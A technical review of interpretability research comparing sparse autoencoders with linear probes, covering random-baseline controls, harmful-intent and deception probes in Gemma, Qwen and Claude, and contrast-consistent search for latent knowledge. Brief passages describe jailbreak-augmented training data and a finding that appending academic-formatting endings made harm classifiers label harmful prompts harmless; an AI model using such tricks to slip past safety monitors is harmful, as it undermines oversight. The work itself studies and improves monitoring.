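Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when low reconstruction error guarantees the right features. They model an activation as x = Ws, where s lists the true strengths and the columns of W are the feature directions. Their SAE uses the same matrix A to encode and decode:

z = σ(Ax)

x̂ = Aᵀz

Here σ is a sparse activation function such as ReLU. There are no offsets and no sparsity penalty. The theorem makes these assumptions:

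- Features are active independently of one another, all with the same probability.
- No two feature directions have a positive inner product, so they are perpendicular or point partly away from each other.
- The dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features.

As the probability of activity approaches zero, setting A to Wᵀ minimises the reconstruction error, and the latents equal the true strengths, apart from their order and any unused latents. This solution is unique if the numbers of latents and features are equal.

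These conditions are very restrictive. The proof relies on activations almost never containing two features at once. With 3,200 features, each would have to be active far less than once in 3,200 activations, but in the simple setting of "Sanity Checks" each is active once in 160. The condition on inner products also limits the number of features to twice the number of dimensions, or 200 in a 100-dimensional space, while superposition is supposed to allow far more.

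When several features are active at once, the same matrix still minimises the error for certain regular arrangements of directions, but the latents can have the wrong strengths. Cui and colleagues give an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and true strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is

(0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2)

and the latents come out at 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. The dictionary has all the right directions and rebuilds the activation with no error at all.

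Whether the SAE is at fault here is debatable. Strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation as 1.0 and 0.8, so no encoder could distinguish the two pairs. The later layers of the model couldn't either, if this activation is all they receive.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the entries of the reconstruction error:

E‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²

Γ is a diagonal matrix with smaller weights for entries where more features overlap. Since the overlap is unknown in practice, the method estimates it from variances, assuming that an entry with high variance mixes fewer features. On synthetic data, this weighting brought the latents closer to the true strengths when many features were active. On Pythia-160M, it raised the average automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. But a higher interpretability score is weak evidence of better recovery, because dictionaries with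 random parts can also score well.

### Freezing parts of a dictionary at random values

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. One has a frozen decoder, so its latents keep random directions. Another has a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The last has a frozen encoder, so training can change the threshold at which a latent fires but not the direction along which it measures. They trained all of them on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, and scored them in four ways:

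- Variance explained measures reconstruction.
- For interpretability, GPT-4o mini describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, then predicts from the description which of 100 other passages activate it.
- Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a classifier on it.
- Causal editing swaps latent values between two subjects. Giving Paris the values of Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

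The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 160 active latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
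| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The trained dictionary scored 0.90 on interpretability and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Latents in the restricted dictionaries had descriptions as abstract as "words expressing kindness". About 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 even with a frozen encoder.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline comes close on every metric. Their headline figures compare the best baseline for each metric with the trained SAEs, at 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The soft-frozen dictionary matches the trained one on editing but is 13 points behind on probing with five latents. Across all the models and layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons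 on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on editing.

### How random the baselines are

A dictionary with a frozen decoder still learns when each latent should fire, because its encoder is still trained. Probing uses only the latents' activations, so the 0.692 in the table largely reflects what the encoder learned. Freezing the encoder gives a better control for probing. The dictionary with a frozen encoder scored 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5, so its margin over chance was more than a third smaller than the trained dictionary's. The margin that remains may come from choosing the best of 73,728 latents, some of which will match a concept by luck.

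The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to line up exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But partial alignment is easy. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature f, so a latent can point along

0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, which the rule permits, and about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum cosine with the feature to about 0.31, and the editing score falls from 0.728 to 0.681.

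They chose this baseline because ordinary training seemed to change latents very little. After 5 per cent of training, a JumpReLU dictionary already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its latents still pointed in nearly the same direction as at the start. They call this lazy training and present it as a hypothesis, which would fit the finding that different random seeds produce different latents.

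An edit that does nothing gets an editing score of about 0.5, because it never changes the chosen fact but always preserves the others. In Llama 3 8B, one baseline collapsed during training. It explained none of the variance, and its probes did no better than guessing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary, so a near-tie on this layer means very little. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained and soft-frozen dictionaries both score well above 0.5, so their tie is more informative.

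### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They kept the trained token vectors in some copies and randomised them in others. They also trained SAEs on the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that repeated tokens had unrelated inputs.

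A language model then wrote an explanation for each latent and used it to judge whether the latent fired on highlighted tokens in new passages. In the largest model, latents from the trained and randomised networks scored about equally well, and only the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

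Good explanations are possible in a random network because a given token enters it as the same vector every time. A latent that fires on "Tuesday" is easy to explain correctly whether or not the network has learned anything about days. Random layers can also preserve sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix M gives a sum of equally few new directions:

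M(s₁f₁ + s₂f₂) = s₁(Mf₁) + s₂(Mf₂)

Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may even make their inputs look sparser, but did not determine how much each effect contributes.

The trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts an accurate explanation of a trivial latent as much as one of an abstract latent.

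### Latents that follow grammar but do not control it

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* trained small two-layer transformers on text generated by known rules, namely sequences of matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simplified English grammar. It then trained SAEs on the first layer's output.

For the arithmetic expressions, one latent was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish a sequence. The team fixed this latent at its highest value, at zero and at the negative of its highest value. The model still produced the correct number of expressions every time, in examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more. The team also activated a latent for adjectives. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so this should have produced more nouns, but the mix of words hardly changed.

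The model must track the count somehow, because more than 99 per cent of its sequences are valid. It may store the count in several places, or in a form that the latent correlates with but isn't part of. The latent is still useful for reading whether one expression remains, but it can't explain how the model finishes the sequence.

The team then added a loss term to encourage latents with predictable effects. It blends the latents of two tokens and requires the model's output to be the same blend of the two original outputs. The new dictionaries had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the following words in line with the grammar, although large changes made the sentences ungrammatical. The method produced no such latents for brackets or arithmetic. The team attributes this to the new term favouring latents with a roughly linear effect on the output, whereas counting depends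 on attention, which is highly nonlinear.

Routine settings also had a large effect. For the English grammar, the model produced valid sentences with TopK reconstructions 92 per cent of the time when the team did not normalise the activations, but only 0.4 per cent of the time when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions.

### Whether a tie condemns the dictionary or the metric

When a random control scores as well as a trained dictionary, the score is not evidence that the dictionary found the model's features, though it may still have found them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues likewise say they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. The results of the synthetic tests are harder to blame on the metrics, because the researchers compared the latents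 directly with the true features.

In chess, Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest that language is easier for a random network because many concepts correspond to rare words, whereas useful chess concepts need not be rare or tied to one move.

For implicit knowledge, a randomised copy of the model is most informative as a control when the concept can't be identified from the words alone, such as whether a chemistry statement is true. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, with several seeds, and comparing the results on each metric. This shows whether a dictionary does better than chance. Finding out whether it is the best tool for a known concept requires a comparison with supervised probes.

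## Harmful intent in Gemma 2: dictionary against linear probe

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with linear probes on a practical task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because a probe might rely on accidental patterns in its training data. But a linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on those prompts, and classifiers built on SAEs generally did worse. The team then cut back its research on SAEs.

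### Harmful intent and harmful words

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and took activations from layer 20, where probing worked most reliably. The training set combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model agreed to help.

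To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text into innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. Its prompts also came from other datasets, including one of harmless requests that sound toxic. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

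Each prompt has many tokens, and the team needed a single score per prompt. Taking the highest value across all the tokens generally worked best. Using only the value at the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about harm there.

### Near-perfect probes and weaker latents

The team measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

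The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents were much worse and could not fit even the training examples. Sets of latents did better, and those with about five or more closed most of the gap to the linear probe. Sets of about 20 were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training distribution but clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set. The team had instead predicted that the linear probe would do better on familiar prompts and the latents would do better on unfamiliar ones.

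One possible reason was that Google's public SAEs lacked latents for chat, because their training data did not include the model's own replies to users. The team therefore trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that specialised training data will fix a missing concept, although random variation between SAEs could have hidden a small gain.

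### What a probe loses on the reconstruction

A set of 20 latents might do badly simply because harmful intent needs more than 20. To check how much the dictionary as a whole preserves, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. Such a probe can draw on every latent, since

w · (Dz + b) = (Dᵀw) · z + w · b

The table shows how much lower the AUROC was than that of a probe on the original activations.

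| Dictionary | Training set | New prompts of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, meaning the kind that trained the probe, the reconstruction seems to preserve almost everything relevant to harmful intent. On unfamiliar prompts, the original dictionary's loss is about 27 times as large. A probe on its reconstructions ranks about 1 in 550 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order when the prompts are familiar, and about 1 in 20 when they are not. Testing a dictionary only on familiar prompts can therefore hide most of the loss.

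Despite this result, the reconstruction may still contain the information that seems to be missing. A probe learns its weights from the training prompts, and if the reconstruction weakens the signal for harmful intent, training may give more weight to cues that work only on those prompts. Different weights might still recover the signal. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help to show whether the signal is still there.

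*Decodability is Not Causality* reports a related problem with a published deception probe for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Because the probe is linear, its score divides exactly between the reconstruction x̂ and the error:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's margin, a measure of how clearly it separates the classes, and the rest lay in the reconstruction error. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the originals. This probe kept its original weights, whereas Smith and colleagues retrained theirs, so a retrained probe might recover more of the margin. But listing the published probe's strongest latents would explain only a minor part of what it measures.

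### Why the latents did worse

Both kinds of classifier were nearly perfect on new prompts of the training kind, so neither had merely memorised its examples. The difference came from how much each relied on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict harm in the training distribution but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a small set of latents would capture these and leave out the accidents. They consider several reasons why this failed:

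- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, so even a perfect dictionary would need many latents.
- The dictionary may have latents for the right concepts but represent them poorly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions.
- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns as well as real ones, so that limiting the number of latents doesn't favour the real ones.

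They suspect a mixture of these reasons. Better SAEs could help with the second and third, but the first would limit what any SAE could do with a few latents. I think the test on reconstructions shows that the dictionary is at least partly at fault, so the first reason can't be the whole explanation. A perfect dictionary would reconstruct the activation exactly, and a probe that can use every latent would then lose nothing, however complicated the concept.

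A commenter on the study objected that the test favours probes. The researchers chose a human concept and wrote labels for it, while the SAE may have learned the model's own, slightly different version of harmful intent. That version could match the labels less closely but predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict what the model will do, such as refusing a request after reading part of it. This would test more fairly whether a dictionary reveals the model's own concepts, but it would not help someone who needs a reliable detector of harmful requests.

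Smith and colleagues say that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge, and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research and turned to comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting reasoning models. They speculate that the field has invested too much in SAEs, though they still consider them useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

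### A comparison across 113 datasets

A result for one concept in one model may not hold for others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to difficult ones, such as deciding whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

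The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines, all using the raw activations, were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

With so many classifiers, an SAE probe will sometimes score highest by luck. The team therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, then recorded that method's score on separate test data. They did this first with only the baselines and then with the SAE probes added. The difference in test scores estimates what a practitioner would gain from SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

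Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were poor. If a concept has its own latent, a few examples might be enough to find it, while a linear probe has to learn thousands of weights. They tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Neither change produced a meaningful average gain, even though the selection procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because wrong labels make validation unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in this test, and again found no advantage.

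In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe several early successes that disappeared under stricter comparisons. For example, SAEs had seemed to perform best on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers chose the top method by its test score.

A commenter on that post doubted that even an ideal SAE would outperform the baselines. The experiments used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent some concepts in a different layer or as a combination of many features. An ordinary probe can combine many weak clues in a way that a small set of latents cannot. Someone who replied agreed that using a single layer somewhat favoured the baselines, but did not expect trying more layers to make a big difference.

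Newer SAE designs have not changed these results much. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight types of SAE released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat the available SAE baselines on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but improved only marginally on the 113 datasets.

### Moving to another language or subject

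A latent can detect a concept accurately on one dataset and still represent something narrower than its label. One latent in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. None of 15 other languages activated it as strongly as English. Across eight tests with altered data, including translations and cartoon characters in place of historical figures, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

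The team first suspected that the SAE probes included irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the top one. On two of three tasks, this raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the original drop. The "living room" latent was relevant but did not cover the whole concept.

Linear probes do not always generalise well either. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether Gemma 2 represents that it can answer a question. Being able to answer is closer to implicit knowledge than a topic is, because it may depend on what the model knows. They trained classifiers on 2,000 questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. On new questions of the same kind, the best latents in layer 31 were right about 80 per cent of the time and linear probes about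 90 per cent.

The researchers then tested the same classifiers on other question sets, on equations with missing values, and on questions about the ages of famous and invented people. Both methods did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on another set of questions about passages. The probe did badly on the questions about people, and some latents did considerably better.

In layer 20, the latents chosen on the original questions did worse on most other tasks. The same dictionary contained better latents for several of those tasks, but the search had not selected them. Heindrich and colleagues see this as a sign of potential. However, finding those latents requires labelled examples from the new task, which could also be used to train a new probe. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the other tasks.

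*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also qualifies the near-perfect score in the DeepMind study. It tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold chosen on one dataset also failed to carry over to another. This threshold problem does not show up in AUROC, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but may push many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold.

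More varied training data can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on text in several styles, using models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. At both sizes, the probes had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles outside the training data. This suggests that the earlier failures came more from narrow training data than from a limit of linear probes.

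*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained detectors of malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and found that SAE latents were also susceptible to accidental patterns in the datasets. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of concepts. In its toy experiments, sparse coding, which searches for the best set of latents separately for each input, recovered concepts that an SAE missed. This advantage may not carry over to language models, since a similar search on Gemma 2 9B reduced the unexplained variance by only a few per cent.

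### Anthropic's advantage from a whole prompt

The most direct evidence for SAE classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024). The researchers trained classifiers to detect prompts related to biological weapons. They used an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the dictionaries on extra biology text. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

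The researchers pooled latents over the prompt by taking each latent's highest value on any token. On artificially generated prompts, the resulting classifiers were similar to or slightly better than those using raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Latents had their largest advantage on artificial prompts that the team had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which represents data as a string of letters and digits. On these prompts, latents reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This is the reverse of what happened with the "living room" latent, so whether latents carry over between languages depends on the concept and the dictionary.

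Pooling makes sense for latents because each is supposed to represent one thing, and its highest value shows whether that thing occurred anywhere in the prompt. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no such meaning, so taking its highest value is a poor way to pool. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave the baseline an attention probe, which learns which tokens to use:

score = Σ αₜ (xₜ · v), where αₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σ exp(xₛ · q)

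Here xₜ is the activation on token t, v measures the concept, and q determines each token's weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1. SAE probes using only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Pooling the latents raised that share to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could also use attention probes.

Much of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probe the whole prompt and the baseline only the last token. But this does not settle the Anthropic case. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that studies with positive and negative results also differ in their latents, classifiers and datasets, so pooling cannot explain every difference in their results.

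Anthropic's team also trained a separate classifier on the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the latents leave out, and gave its prediction to the latent-based classifier as an extra input. This closed the gap where latents had done worse than raw activations. Surprisingly, the classifier trained on the error alone did about as well as those trained on the latents or the raw activations. The researchers suggest that the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a little of each concept in the error.

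### Why a dictionary misreads a concept's direction

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why passing a concept's direction through an SAE is a poor way to interpret it. They study steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers usually compute a steering vector by running the model on pairs of prompts, one with the behaviour and one without, and averaging the differences between the activations.

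Mayne and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to make such a vector from 340 pairs of prompts about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They passed the vector through a public SAE, and the two strongest latents had activations of 95.04 and 36.34. A vector of zeros gave 89.06 and 35.94 for the same latents, so the SAE's output mostly reflected its own constant offsets.

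Those offsets exist because all activations share some default content. Suppose this content contributes −90 to a latent's measurement. During training, the SAE learns an offset of about +90, so the latent stays near zero on ordinary text. A steering vector made by subtracting one activation from another lacks the shared content, but the SAE still adds the offset, so the latent fires at about 90. Making the steering vector longer does not restore the shared content.

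The SAE also cannot represent a decrease in a latent's strength. If a latent has strength 1 on prompts with the behaviour and 3 on those without, the correct difference is −2, but ReLU and its variants replace this with zero. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51.2 per cent were stronger on the prompts without the behaviour. A decrease along one latent's direction can also look like an increase along another that points the opposite way. In one example from Mayne and colleagues, the two latents had a cosine similarity of −0.82, and the second fired on the steering vector although it rarely fired on the prompts themselves.

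One proposal is to run the SAE on both activations first and then subtract the latents' values. This keeps the inputs normal and allows negative differences, but it introduces the SAE's error twice. The same caution applies to interpreting a harmful-intent probe, because its weights form a direction rather than a normal activation.

### Finding errors in datasets

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in an early version of their experiment, before the main comparison. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The harmless data contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences, which also improved the data for the linear probe. The published comparison therefore slightly understates how useful the SAEs were.

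Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault in their artificial data, where instructions about academic formatting appeared mostly in harmless prompts. They took 300 harmful prompts and added each of three endings about abstracts, keywords and word counts. Both the latent-based and raw-activation classifiers then labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. Endings based on the most important raw activation entries, such as thanking the model in advance, were much less effective.

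Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such faults. In a dataset of human and AI text, a latent for punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Another latent helped find errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It fired on many ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical", and logistic regression found similar ones. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the label in 25 per cent of cases. Native English speakers had disagreed with only 13 per cent of the labels in an earlier check, so some of the models' corrections may be wrong.

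On the sentences that the models considered mislabelled, the single latent classified grammar more accurately than logistic regression did. The two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the rest.

Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs considerably easier to use for this work, because the website Neuronpedia already provides descriptions and examples for many latents. They also expect their simpler method to miss a pattern that is only the second or third most important, whereas an SAE can list several at once. However, the descriptions of latents need checking, since one latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

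Average interpretability scores can also overstate how interpretable the latents a user sees will be. Smith and colleagues observed that latents that fire often tend to be harder to interpret. If 500 of 131,000 latents each fire on a tenth of tokens, an average of 50 of them are active on each token. If 100 latents are active per token in total, half of those a user sees come from 0.4 per cent of the dictionary. They therefore recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

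### Discovering concepts nobody asked about

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the disappointing results mostly concern known concepts, which researchers choose in advance to detect or change. They think SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, because a dictionary provides a manageable list of candidates.

The main example is a method for explaining patterns in text, such as why some news headlines attract more readers. Researchers train an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, choose the latents that best predict readership, and have a language model describe them. The descriptions become hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain subject receive more clicks. Researchers can then label the headlines by subject and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but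 it can still suggest the right hypothesis.

Unlike many claims about SAEs, this one has been compared with simpler methods. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, using topic models or choosing entries from the original vectors, and that human raters found them more helpful. Movva also led the work on the SAE method, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The result also concerns patterns in a collection of texts rather than information that a model contains but does not output.

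The evidence on data faults supports a weaker claim, because a linear probe found the same problems with more effort. A commenter on the DeepMind study found it similarly unclear whether SAEs suggest better explanations of model behaviour than methods that examine only the model's inputs and outputs, which don't need a dictionary that takes a lot of compute to train. Peng and colleagues also accept that their distinction has exceptions, and cite more recent work where SAEs did well on known concepts.

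Another use falls between detection and discovery. A commenter who had worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper, described a classifier that predicted people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers knew about this problem but assumed they had no labelled data to separate gender from profession. A linear probe for gender would have required such data, but they could still find and remove the latents that seemed to represent gender. The commenter acknowledged that deleting certain words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

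Directly checking a hypothesis protects against being misled by latents, but it doesn't help with the rare concepts that dictionaries tend to miss, because nobody will think to check for them.

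## Probes for what a model takes to be true

People can tell whether a prompt is harmful by reading it, so they can label examples to train a probe for harmful intent. Training a truth probe the same way requires statements that people already know to be true or false, but the probe would be most valuable on questions that nobody can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). Because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, CCS looks for a direction in the activations that classifies one as true and the other as false.

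### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the model's activation at the last token of each text. The most obvious difference between these activations comes from the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No".

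A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always returning 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The estimated probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

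Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The first term of the loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The estimate for "Yes" is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85. If the probe gave 0.5 to both texts, the loss would be 0.25.

Now suppose the probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No". The loss is still 0.05, but the estimate is 0.15, so the probe classifies "cats are mammals" as false. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on each dataset, which requires some labels. They also outline a way to choose without labels.

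"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic and common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. A CCS probe trained on one dataset often worked about as well on another, even when the answer words differed.

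In another test, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS on the same model stayed accurate, going from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that the activations still contained the right answers when the output was wrong. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers.

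### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

The argument for CCS is that few features other than truth reverse when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. Take any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. Let the probe return h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. Both terms of the loss are then zero:

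[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question contains a digit.

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Digit probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 3 + 4 = 7? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have a loss of zero, although the second labels as true the claims that cats are not mammals and that 22 + 59 is 237. The loss depends only on whether the probe's output reverses when "Yes" becomes "No", and a probe can do this for any property of the question.

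The same problem affects imperfect probes. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on any question reverses the probe's answer but leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. So for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that gives those answers. Farquhar and colleagues prove this slightly differently, by replacing p with 1 − p on the chosen questions and using a symmetrical version of the loss.

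These proofs show only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to express them. In practice, training tends to find a property that the activations represent prominently. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes this property is knowledge once the difference between "Yes" and "No" has been removed.

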